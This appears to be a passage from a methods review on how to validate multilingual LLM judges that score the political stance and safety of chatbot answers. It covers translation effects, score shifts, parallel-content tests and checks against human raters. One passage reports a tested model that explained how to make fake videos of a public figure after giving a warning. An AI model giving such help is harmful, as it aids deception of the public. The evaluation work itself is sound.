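Röttger and colleagues validated this method against human labels, but only in English. They tested 13 models as scorers on 500 human-labelled responses. The best was Llama 3.1 70B, with a macro F1 of 0.77. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every label equal weight, however rare. It falls when the scorer misses answers with a label and when it assigns the label wrongly. Merging "only positive" with "mostly positive", and likewise for negative, raised the score to 0.88, and the model almost never confused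 positive with negative.

These results are good for English but do not show that the judge works in German or Italian. The prompt printed by Weeber and colleagues also contains an error. Its definition of label 4, for mostly negative texts, ends by calling the example a "2", the label for mostly positive ones. A judge that followed this sentence would reverse the stance. A team that borrows a prompt should therefore test its own version in its own languages.

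*Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a review, found growing evidence that language models improve stance detection, but also cases where trained classifiers did better. LLM judges vary widely in accuracy. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the median score of several judges correlated with the human consensus at 0.85, although the two fell on the same side of neutral for only 80.5% of texts. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the correlation was 0.626 for responses from the condition where the judges disagreed most with one another.

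There is little evidence on how stance accuracy varies by language, but tests of general language ability suggest large differences. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that the best models reached almost 99% accuracy in the languages with the most training data. In the languages with the least, all models scored between 60% and 69% on a test where guessing gives 50%. A scorer this weak in a language is unlikely to recognise a hedged stance in it.

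Amayuelas and colleagues trained a separate small classifier for each combination of model, language and topic instead of using a common scorer. For each combination, the model wrote ten texts in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones. The classifier learned to tell the texts in favour from those against, then placed the neutral texts on a scale from −1 to +1. This method requires no translation of the answers and no labeled data, but its scores for individual texts correlated with those of human raters at only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two humans. Averages by topic correlated at 0.51 to 0.77.

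The scale also differs by language. If a model writes a weaker case against immigration in Thai than in English, the same neutral text may get a different score in Thai. The method therefore shows where a model's neutral texts fall between its own two extremes, but not whether those extremes are equally far apart in every language.

### Whether a judge's own leanings affect its labels

An LLM judge may have political leanings like those of the models it scores, and *Rethinking stance detection* warns that these could slant its labels. The clearest sign of such a problem comes from *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), in which three small models labeled 280 English tweets about abortion. Human annotators labeled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion. The models labeled only 27.9%, 43.9% and 43.9% as against, and labeled many of the others as having no stance. Asking the models to reason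 first raised one model's figure to 53.9%, but none of the four prompts removed the problem.

Kotte calls this neutrality bias and suspects that it comes from the training that makes models cautious, but the test does not establish the cause. Because most of the tweets opposed abortion, the models may have missed strong stances in general, or opposition to abortion in particular. They may also have had trouble with short, allusive texts, and larger models might do better.

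Other judges exaggerate effects instead. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared human and model labels of the political leaning of news articles. With labels from models that had no task-specific training, an article's sentiment appeared to affect its perceived leaning more than it did with human labels. Further training often reduced this exaggeration.

Neither study compares languages, so we don't know whether a judge's leanings distort its labels more in some languages than in others. Using judges from different developers at least shows which results depend on the judge. Amayuelas and colleagues had three judges assess whether models helped equally with requests for and against a position. The share of request pairs judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, but all three judges identified the same problem topics and the same direction of bias.

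### The original text or an English translation

A scorer can read the original Swahili answer or an English translation. Reading the original preserves idioms, hedges and polite refusals, but accuracy then depends on how well the scorer understands Swahili. Translation lets the scorer work in English, but the scorer can't recover a stance that the translation has lost.

Suppose a scorer recognises 90% of the answers that express agreement in English, and machine translation preserves the agreement in 98% of French answers but only 88% of Swahili ones. If the scorer misses every answer whose agreement was lost, its sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88 for French and 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.79 for Swahili. The error rate still differs between the languages, even though the scorer reads only English. Translating the Swahili answers helps only if the scorer's sensitivity on the originals would be below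 0.79.

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three models in 12 languages and found that they consistently understood several Romance languages better than English. Translating Spanish or Italian answers into English before scoring may therefore add errors without any benefit. The scorer has more to gain from translation when the answers are in languages with little training data, but those translations are probably worse too.

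*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* translated answers into English before a language model labeled their stance. It found that changing the prompt language shifted stances more than any other method tested, often towards the side that speaks the language. Human validation found 58 of 60 sampled labels correct. But only 525 of the 3,117 answers came from translated prompts, so a random sample of 60 would include about ten of them. Even if all ten were labeled correctly, this would be weak evidence that the scorer is accurate on such answers, because a scorer that got a quarter of them wrong would still label ten in a row correctly about 6% of the time.

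Osman and colleagues used 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries as prompts, and instead had a program translate all non-English posts into English before the models saw them. The scorer therefore only has to work in one language. But the models read American posts as written and Russian and Ukrainian posts in machine translation. If a translation made a post sound harsher, a model's response might oppose the post for that reason.

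The paper lists translation among the components that its human evaluations show to be reliable, but the evaluations it describes cover the stance labels and not the translations. Annotators judged the labels correct for 31 of 35 replies (89%) and 28 of 35 comments (80%). With so few comment labels, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 90%.

To detect translation errors, human raters have to label the original answers. Raters who see only the translation will be misled by the same errors as the scorer and will agree with its wrong labels.

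### Training a scorer for a language

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained judges to rate the quality of answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. These judges did not score stance, but a team training a stance scorer faces the same choices. The researchers machine-translated 100,000 English training examples into Spanish and Basque and kept the scoring instructions in English, which worked better in this test. The table shows the average correlation between the reference scores and those of three models with 8 billion parameters, on test questions similar to the training data.

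| Training data | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Training the judge in any one language improved it in all three. English training gave the best English judge but left a difference of 0.20 in correlation between English and Basque. Training on all three languages lowered the English result slightly and reduced that difference to 0.03. The judge trained on all three is probably better for a study that compares languages, because its accuracy is more even. But similar correlations do not rule out the shifts in average score described earlier.

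Using a model already adapted to a language can make up for a lack of training examples in that language. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, reached 0.760 on the Basque test after training only on English examples, while the ordinary Llama model reached 0.717 after training on Basque examples.

Training can also make a judge worse at scoring a different kind of text. On a second test with different questions, training lowered the 70-billion-parameter Latxa's correlation with human scores from 0.594 to 0.440 in English, from 0.476 to 0.350 in Spanish and from 0.424 to 0.336 in Basque. During training, the model had increasingly given the highest score. GPT-5.2, with no extra training, did best on this test, at 0.684, 0.577 and 0.606 in the same three languages. A team that trains a stance scorer on tweets and then applies it to long chatbot answers runs the same risk.

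The Spanish and Basque test items are translations of English ones and keep the scores given to the English originals. The results therefore do not show how well the judges handle text originally written in Basque, with its own ways of hedging or refusing.

### The label set

A scorer that can choose only "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" has to give one of these labels even to answers that fit none of them, such as refusals. Suppose that in English 60 of 100 answers agree with a claim and 40 disagree, while in Swahili 48 agree, 32 disagree and 20 are refusals. With +1 for agree and −1 for disagree, the English average is +0.20. The Swahili average is +0.20 if the team leaves out the refusals, +0.16 if it counts them as neutral, and −0.04 if the scorer labels them "disagree". The actual difference is that the model refuses more often in Swahili, and none of these averages shows it.

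Refusals made up 12% of responses in the sample that Röttger and colleagues used to test their scorers. The classifier in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* had no neutral or refusal label, so it would have scored any refusal as agreement or disagreement.

A separate label for refusals helps only if the scorer recognises them in every language. Amayuelas and colleagues searched for refusals using a list of typical phrases in each language and checked every match by hand, which left 790. Checking the matches removes false positives but cannot find refusals that use phrases missing from the list. This matters most in languages where refusals are indirect.

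Off-topic answers differ from neutral ones because they contain no position on the claim. In the disagreements between formats that Osman and colleagues examined, ten of 90 responses missed the main point of the post, and in nine the model said it lacked enough information. Their judge's "not sure" label covered mixed, vague and unclear responses alike. Garbled answers need their own label because they show that the model struggles with the language, whereas a clear statement that it lacks information is a readable answer. Human raters should check this label too, since a scorer with poor Sindhi might call a fluent Sindhi answer garbled.

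Models also reply in the wrong language, and *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found this to be much more common in languages with little training data. Suppose a model agrees with a claim in 60% of its English answers and 30% of its Swahili ones. If a third of its answers to Swahili prompts are in English, and 60% of those agree, the measured rate for Swahili prompts is 40%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. The 40% is accurate for what people who write in Swahili receive, but it overstates how often the model agrees when it answers in Swahili. An answer in the wrong language, or in a mixture of two, can still take a clear stance, so a team should record each answer's language separately from its stance and calculate both rates.

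## Testing whether a scorer treats the same content alike in every language

A scorer that labels an English answer "agree" should give the same label to a faithful Swahili translation. Researchers can test this with parallel content, which they make by having people translate a set of answers into several languages. They then run the scorer on every version. The test needs no human labels because every version of an answer should take the same stance, so any difference between their labels must come from the scorer or the translation.

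This table shows an invented result for 200 English answers and their Swahili translations:

| English label | Swahili: agree | Swahili: not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Not agree | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Total | 68 | 132 | 200 |

The label changes for 24 of the 200 answers, or 12%. The scorer finds 40% agreement in English and 34% in Swahili, a gap of 6 points that does not exist in the texts. The gap is smaller than 12 points because 18 answers lose the "agree" label in Swahili and 6 gain it, so the changes partly cancel out. If the scorer were equally likely to change a label in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. An LLM judge may also change some labels when it reads the same text twice, so the team should run it twice on the English versions to count those changes.

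A gap measured this way holds only for a similar mix of agreeing and non-agreeing answers. Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in English, and 0.80 and 0.15 in Swahili. If half the test answers agree with the claim, the scorer reports 47.5% agreement in both languages and seems to treat them alike. But if a fifth of the answers in the real study agree, it reports 22% in English and 28% in Swahili. A team can detect the difference by comparing the languages separately for answers that agree and answers that do not. This requires human labels, but only in one language.

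### How often verdicts change

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran this kind of test on five judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. They used parallel datasets for five tasks, covering 25 languages in all, and each judge assessed the same answers in every language of a dataset. The judge either decided whether an answer was correct or graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater.

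The reported average kappa is about 0.3, but the published values for each judge and task average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. The next table gives the averages by task.

| Task | Yes/no verdicts | Grades from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Machine translation | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.19 |

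These kappas are hard to interpret because every answer was a correct reference answer from the dataset. A good judge would accept nearly all of them, and kappa can be low when one verdict dominates, even if verdicts rarely change between languages. In question answering, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdict differed between two languages only about 4% of the time. Llama 3.3 had a similarly low kappa of 0.07 on the same task but accepted only 79.0% of the answers, which implies that its verdict differed about 31% of the time. The highest kappa in the study, 0.54 for GPT-4o on summaries, corresponds to a difference about 21% of the time. Teams running this test should therefore report the share of changed verdicts as well as kappa.

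The test included no wrong answers, so it also could not show whether the judges accept wrong answers more readily in some languages. Similarly, a stance test made up only of answers that agree could not show whether the scorer mistakes other answers for agreement more often in some languages.

Consistency with English varied by language. In question answering, the kappa between a judge's English verdicts and its Spanish or German ones was between 0.30 and 0.61. In mathematics, the kappa between one judge's English and Telugu verdicts was 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Among versions of Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest on machine translation. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, had no clear advantage either.

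With a general grading scale, asking GPT-4o for a short explanation raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 in question answering and from 0.11 to 0.13 in machine translation. Detailed rules for each grade did not reliably raise kappa, and they lowered it in question answering.

### Shifts in scores

A scorer can also give systematically higher scores in one language than in another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* tested this with instructions and responses that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Four LLM judges rated the responses from 1 to 5. Four reward models, which are mostly used to train other models, also gave the responses numerical scores.

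The judges' average score was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian, a range of about half a point for identical content. The reward models showed a similar pattern, with Greek highest and English lowest. The less web text a language had, the higher its responses tended to score, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models. Even the languages with the least text have a moderate amount of data, and the study includes none like Swahili or Amharic. The researchers also translated the judges' instructions, which may have contributed to the shift, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the reward models received no instructions.

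Researchers usually validate such evaluators by their pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the evaluator scores the better response higher. This measure cannot detect a shift that affects a whole language, because adding the same amount to every score in that language leaves their order unchanged. The shift matters when a fixed threshold decides which responses pass. Suppose the threshold is 2.3, and a bad response scores 2.0 in English and 2.5 in Hindi. It passes only in Hindi, even if the evaluator scores a better response higher in both languages.

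At a threshold that half of all responses passed, pass rates differed between languages by up to 43 points. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, one of the reward models, picked the better response to safety-related prompts 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it passed 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse response, which accepted this premise, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. The paper describes pairwise accuracy as above 90%, but the evaluators' averages range from 80% to 91%. Pass rates still differed by up to 34 points among cases with accuracy above 95%, so low accuracy does not explain the result.

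A stance classifier that labels an answer "agree" when its score exceeds a cut-off can have the same problem. If it gives Hindi answers higher scores than equivalent answers in other languages, it will label more of the Hindi answers "agree", no matter how well it ranks them against each other.

The researchers tested two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on safety prompts and difficult chat prompts. The judges' average scores differed between languages by 0.55 to 1.28 points, and their acceptance rates by 14 to 33 points. The researchers call these frontier models, but much stronger models are now available, whose scores may vary less between languages.

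Subtracting each language's average shift reduced the reward models' average acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Some of the gap remained because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, and because language affected some responses more than others. The correction amounts to setting a separate threshold for each language, so it relies on identifying each text's language correctly. A team studying stance would have to estimate the shift from parallel content, because subtracting the averages of a model's real answers would also remove any true difference in stance between languages.

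### Leniency or scores closer to the middle

The study analysed scores only for the worse response in each pair. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compared scores for good and bad responses in 122 languages. It used human-translated reading tests, with 50 items per language. The good response was a complete test, and the bad one combined passages, questions and answer choices from different tests, shuffled the same way in every language. In languages with less data, evaluators scored the bad responses higher but the good ones lower, which greater leniency alone would not explain.

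Some of the apparent leniency in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* may therefore be movement towards the middle of the scale. The equivalent in stance scoring would be a scorer that, in Swahili, both misses more agreement and reports more agreement where there is none, as in the example with equal rates of 47.5%.

Son and colleagues measure this with a Language Consistency Index. For each language, they take the difference between the average scores of good and bad responses and divide it by the largest such difference in any language. The index is the average of these ratios. If the differences are 4 points in English, 3 in Thai and 2 in Amharic, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.75. The proprietary judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6. Like pairwise accuracy, the index does not change when good and bad scores rise by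 the same amount, so a team also needs to check the two averages separately.

The written feedback of one open judge, Prometheus 2, suggests that average scores moved towards the middle partly because the judge gave extreme scores for the wrong reasons. It gave a good reading test 5 points in English but 1 point in Malayalam, because the question was supposedly "disconnected from the passage". It gave a shuffled test 1 point in English but 5 points in Amharic, where it praised a connection that did not exist.

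*MM-Eval* also tests whether evaluators pick the better of two responses in 18 languages. The 12 evaluators chose correctly 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On safety, their accuracy was 18.4% lower in languages with little data than in English. The evaluators date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Whether uncertainty explains the shift

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* proposes that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. To test this, the researchers measured how improbable each response was under the language model underlying each reward model, using the negative log-likelihood summed over the whole response. Less probable text has a higher value. Because the content was the same in every language, a higher average for one language suggests that the language itself is harder for the model.

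Languages with a higher average received higher scores. The rank correlation across the 23 languages was 0.81 when the researchers combined all four reward models, and between 0.35 and 0.67 for individual models. For two of the LLM judges, the researchers instead measured how much five explanations of the same score differed in meaning, and found correlations of 0.65 and 0.68.

Two further tests show that uncertainty is not the whole explanation. First, the researchers predicted scores from uncertainty alone. Adding language as a predictor significantly improved the predictions in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. Second, they compared responses within each language. If uncertainty directly raised scores, more surprising responses should score higher than less surprising ones. They did for most models on reasoning and safety tasks, but on difficult chat prompts three of the four models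 tended to give the more surprising responses lower scores.

The correlation between languages could have another cause, because languages with less training data are harder for the model and also differ in many other ways, any of which might affect the scores. So a team scoring stance cannot correct a shift just by measuring the scorer's uncertainty.

### Whether models keep the same ranking

When a study only compares models by how often they agree or how well they write, the scorer needs to rank them the same way in every language. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The models received the same kinds of settings in each language, such as industry, customer problem and length. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 dialogues from each model in each language.

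Chung and Freienthal compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Six models form 15 pairs. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both languages, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by 15. Tau was at least 0.70 for grammar, readability and fluency. For coherence, they report −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, close to the 0 expected for unrelated rankings. They conclude that the judge's assessment of coherence does not transfer between these languages.

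The average coherence scores in the same paper do not support this:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

Between Estonian and Finnish, only the top two models swap places, so tau is 13/15, or 0.87. In Hungarian, the top two tie and the bottom two swap places. With the usual adjustment for ties, tau between Hungarian and either of the other languages is about 0.83. An appendix describes the coherence rankings in Finnish and Hungarian as stable, which contradicts the −0.17 in the main text. The reported correlations appear to be wrong, unless they rest on data other than these averages.

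Even if the near-zero correlations are correct, they would be weak evidence against the judge. The top scores are close to the maximum of 3, and scoring one dialogue a point lower reduces a model's average by 0.01. In Estonian, one such change would make the first two models tie, and two would reverse their order. Chung and Freienthal recognise this problem for English, where all the averages are between 2.90 and 2.99, and exclude English from their conclusions about coherence.

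The dialogues themselves may also differ in quality, because the models wrote new ones in each language instead of translating the same ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.34 in Estonian and 2.62 in Finnish, perhaps because it writes less coherent Estonian. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but argue that the content was comparable because a measure of similarity in meaning was about equally high in all three languages. However, the measure compares a model's dialogues only with others it wrote in the same language, so it shows how varied they are, not whether the Estonian dialogues are as good as the Finnish ones.

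Their check with other judges also doesn't show whether the judge treats the same content alike in every language. Six judges gave similar results in Finnish, but they were doing a different task, guessing a dialogue's settings from its text. A better test would give the judge human translations of the same dialogues.

### The language of the instructions

A team can write the judge's instructions in English or in the language of the answers. Chung and Freienthal had a native speaker translate their instructions into Estonian, and average scores changed by less than 0.05. Zubiaga and colleagues also kept their instructions in English, which worked better for the judges they trained.

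*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) found a larger effect in Korean. Six low-cost models from three companies judged whether Korean support dialogues met 12 criteria. Each criterion came in both Korean and English, with four phrasings: a plain requirement, a negated one, one with a condition and one with an exception. Agreement between models from different companies averaged a kappa of 0.687 with Korean instructions and 0.745 with English ones.

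A model's verdict differed between the Korean and English versions of a plain requirement in 10.8% of cases, and in 15.0–15.7% for the other phrasings. Some of these differences are random, because the models did not always give the same verdict when a request was repeated. But for five of the six models, the kappa between repeated runs was at least 0.85.

Negated criteria caused the most trouble. On short dialogues written for the test, the kappa between models was 0.51 for negated Korean criteria and 0.78 for negated English ones. One criterion required a counsellor not to finish without a summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the counsellor's summary but scored it as a violation. Asking for a rationale raised agreement in both languages but did not remove the difference between them.

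The Estonian and Korean results are compatible. Chung and Freienthal compared average scores, which can stay the same when individual verdicts change in opposite directions, whereas Han and Kim compared individual verdicts. Han and Kim had no human labels, so their results do not show that English instructions are more accurate. A Claude model wrote all the Korean material, and no human reviewed it.

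For stance scoring, these findings favour one set of plainly worded instructions for all languages. "Label the answer 'agree' if it supports the claim" is safer than "Do not label the answer 'agree' unless it supports the claim". The team can then translate the instructions and rescore a sample of answers to see how many labels change.

### Panels of judges

Fu and Liu suggest taking the majority verdict of a panel of judges. They tested a panel of Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse on the five tasks, with both yes/no verdicts and grades. The panel was more consistent across languages than its least consistent member in eight of the ten cases, but more consistent than its most consistent member in only two. A panel therefore helps a team that does not know which judge is worst, but a team that has tested its judges may do as well using only the best one.

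A majority vote removes errors only if the judges make them on different answers. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of the Swahili answers that agree. If their errors are independent, at least two of them miss the same answer 10.4% of the time, so the panel's sensitivity is about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for each judge. If all three miss the same answers, the panel's sensitivity is also 0.80.

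Judges may well share errors. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, nearly every evaluator gave some of its highest scores in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and a vote among evaluators would not remove such a shift. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Han and Kim found that, under Korean instructions, two models from the same company agreed about as much (kappa 0.697) as two from different companies (0.687).

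Judges on a panel can also agree closely because they never read text in the language being tested. The three judges in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and other language skills, read only English text that had been translated into another language and back. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, and they agreed as well for languages with little data as for those with more. In a stance study, judges who read the same English translation can agree on a stance that the original answer did not take.

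Two judges can also produce similar totals while disagreeing on many individual answers. Suppose each judge labels 20 of 100 answers "agree" and the two give the same label to 80 of the 100. Only 10 answers then get "agree" from both, so half of the answers that either judge labels "agree" get a different label from the other. A team that studied only the answers labeled "agree", for example to see which languages they came from, could reach different conclusions depending on the judge.

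### Consistent but wrong

A scorer that labels every answer "agree" passes a parallel-content test perfectly. Less extreme versions of this problem are harder to notice. For example, a scorer that mistakes polite disagreement for a neutral answer in every language will produce consistent labels but wrong rates. In Fu and Liu's study, GPT-4o had its highest kappa on summaries, yet it rejected about a third of the reference summaries.

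Researchers can still avoid human labels by altering texts so that they know the right verdict in advance. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged good answers, for example by cutting sentences, changing numbers or adding repetition, and asked a small version of Qwen 2.5 to judge between the original and the damaged version. The judge chose the original 83.5% of the time in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the two answers in Swahili, the judge gave a consistent verdict in only 48% of cases.

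The test used only ten original answers per language, and they were not translations of each other, so some of the difference may come from the texts. The damage may also have been uneven across languages, because one method deletes names by removing capitalised words, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. KC combines accuracy and several biases into a reliability score and reports a 23-point difference between Hindi (0.714) and Swahili (0.550), but the difference is actually 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score.

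To test stance scoring, a native speaker could reverse an answer's stance instead of damaging the answer. The Swahili answer that calls the petrol tax "a reasonable way to cut pollution" would instead call it an unreasonable way. A scorer that labels both versions "agree" has failed, even if it scores English answers correctly. If the team makes the same change to parallel answers in each language, it can compare how often the scorer's label changes to match.

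Translation can also cause labels to differ. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* notes that translation can change sentence complexity and leave traces of the source language, even in carefully matched texts. A translator might turn the English "I would tend to agree" into a firmer Swahili sentence, and the scorer would then be right to label the two differently. Bilingual readers should therefore check every pair whose labels differ, along with some pairs whose labels match.

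The team can also run the test in both directions, translating English answers into Swahili and Swahili answers into English. If the scorer finds less agreement in the Swahili versions both times, the language is the more likely cause. If it finds less agreement in the translated versions both times, translation is the likely cause. Including answers originally written in Swahili also tests the scorer on the idioms and indirect refusals that will appear in the real study.

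## Checking the scorer against human raters in each language

A parallel-content test can show that a scorer treats two languages differently, but a team needs human raters who read the answers in their original language to find out which labels are wrong.

### What multilingual studies check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, the survey of 33 papers, recorded how each paper tested its LLM judge. In 23 papers, the researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Two papers tested only the judge's consistency, and eight did not test it.

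Checking a scorer in only one language often leaves out the languages where errors are most likely. Mendonca and colleagues (2024), for example, built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where ratings already existed. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated an English test into Arabic and relied on the judge's past performance on the English version.

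Three of the eight papers that did not test their judges used them in languages with little training data. Duwal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score Nepali text, citing earlier work on the model's language coverage as justification. Thakur and colleagues (2025) treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yorùbá, as the correct answers. Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) scored Yorùbá answers with three judges from different companies, but no human rated the same answers.

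According to the survey, Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed less with humans when scoring single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Hada and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that it tended to give higher scores when human raters disagreed, especially in languages with less data and in those with non-Latin scripts. Current judges are much stronger, so these results can't be used to estimate their errors, but they are a reason to test a judge in each language.

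The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends validating LLM judges separately for each language and cultural context before relying on them.

### Two exercises by government institutes

In the government AI safety institutes' joint exercise, human raters checked an LLM judge in all ten languages. Vij and colleagues tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, using over 6,000 prompts that the institutes translated. The raters and the judge decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

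The scorer and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The four languages with rates of 5% or less were English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay.

The discrepancy rates are not fully comparable between languages. Outside English, prompts designed to trick the model into breaking its instructions caused the most disagreements, but the Cantonese and Farsi tests did not include them. The models also often replied in the wrong language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so the Telugu rate partly measures how well the judge scores English replies.

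The raters did not all apply the same standard either. One answer in the Cantonese test gave a warning and then explained how to make fake videos of a public figure. The annotator found it questionable but labeled it acceptable because the guidelines seemed to require it. Raters elsewhere labeled similar answers unacceptable. The judge often accepted such answers too, which may help explain its low discrepancy rate in Cantonese.

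The institutes later ran a similar exercise on AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two LLM judges assessed whether two agents had behaved safely, in nine languages. The judges disagreed with human raters in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and in most languages they were more lenient than the raters. Agents passed about 40% of the safety tests in English, only marginally more than in the other languages, so labeling errors could easily hide or reverse these differences.

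### The direction of the errors

A discrepancy rate does not show the direction of the errors, so a team also needs the full confusion matrix. In the report by Vij and colleagues, Japan's institute gives one for each model, based on 400 Japanese answers to prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime.

| Model and reference label | Judge: refusal | Judge: other acceptable | Judge: unacceptable | Total |
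|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, refusal | 67 | 85 | 0 | 152 |
| Model 1, other acceptable | 0 | 167 | 0 | 167 |
| Model 1, unacceptable | 0 | 40 | 41 | 81 |
| Model 2, refusal | 150 | 74 | 0 | 224 |
| Model 2, other acceptable | 0 | 146 | 0 | 146 |
| Model 2, unacceptable | 0 | 19 | 11 | 30 |

In every error, the raters marked an answer as a refusal or as unacceptable, and the judge labeled it an ordinary acceptable answer. Using the judge's labels instead of the raters' would have raised model 1's rate of acceptable answers from 80% to 90% and lowered its refusal rate from 38% to 17%.

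In Kiswahili, the judge labeled significantly more answers as refusals than the raters did. Even if a model refused equally often in Japanese and Kiswahili, the judge's labels would show more refusals in Kiswahili. A reader could not tell this from the discrepancy rates alone.

The Farsi results suggest that the judge missed some refusals because it recognised them only at the beginning of an answer, while Farsi refusals often started with an explanation. In other cases, the model offered a legal alternative without stating that it would not help.

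The matrices also show that a discrepancy rate depends on which labels it counts. Across the 800 Japanese answers, the judge and the raters disagreed about acceptability in 7%, about refusal in 20%, and about one or the other in 27%. In French, they disagreed about acceptability in 3% of answers and about refusal in 8%. The exercise defines its discrepancy rate only as the share of cases where the two evaluations differ. Its French rate of 8.3% is close to the refusal figure, so the published rates may reflect disagreement about refusals more than disagreement about safety. Teams should report a separate rate for each kind of label.

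### Errors that depend on the model

On Japanese prompts, the judge recognised 67% of model 2's refusals but only 44% of model 1's, a difference too large to be chance. It also recognised 37% of model 2's unacceptable answers and 51% of model 1's, but this difference could be chance because model 2 gave only 30 such answers. The language of the answers may have contributed to both differences, since 62% of the answers to these prompts were in English and one model may have used English more than the other.

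Yeom and colleagues similarly found that their LLM judge's error depended on which model it was scoring. They compared the judge with human reviewers on whether short factual answers from nine models were correct. For eight of the models, the share of answers the judge accepted ranged from 12.7 percentage points below the reviewers' share to 4.2 points above it. For the ninth, Qwen2.5-14B, the judge's share was 20 points below the reviewers', with a 95% interval from 10 to 30.

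The judge's error went against Qwen2.5-14B, even though the judge is a further-trained version of that model. Earlier studies cited in the survey found that LLM judges tend to overrate text produced by the same model. A team therefore cannot infer the direction of the error from how closely the judge and the model are related.

The judge's errors also seemed to vary by language. On one of the two sets of factual questions, it accepted the same share of answers as the reviewers did in English and Korean, but a share 11.3 percentage points lower in Chinese and 14.0 points lower in Hindi. These figures come from only about 50 answers per language, and each has a margin of error of about 10 points.

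A scorer's error rates on one model's Swahili answers may not apply to another model's, because one model may refuse in plain words and the other by changing the subject. If a study covers both models, its validation sample has to include answers from both.

### Drawing the validation sample

Because errors can vary by language, model and label, the team should sample from every combination of the three. Six languages, two models and three labels make 36 combinations. Thirty answers from each make 1,080 in total, or 180 per language. The team also needs to record the language each answer is written in, so it can check answers in the wrong language separately.

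The reference labels do not exist yet, so the team has to use the scorer's labels to choose which answers raters read, and correct for this selection when it calculates the error rates. Suppose the scorer labels 200 of 2,000 Swahili answers "refuse". Raters read 100 of these and find that 80 are refusals. They also read 100 of the other 1,800 answers and find five refusals that the scorer missed.

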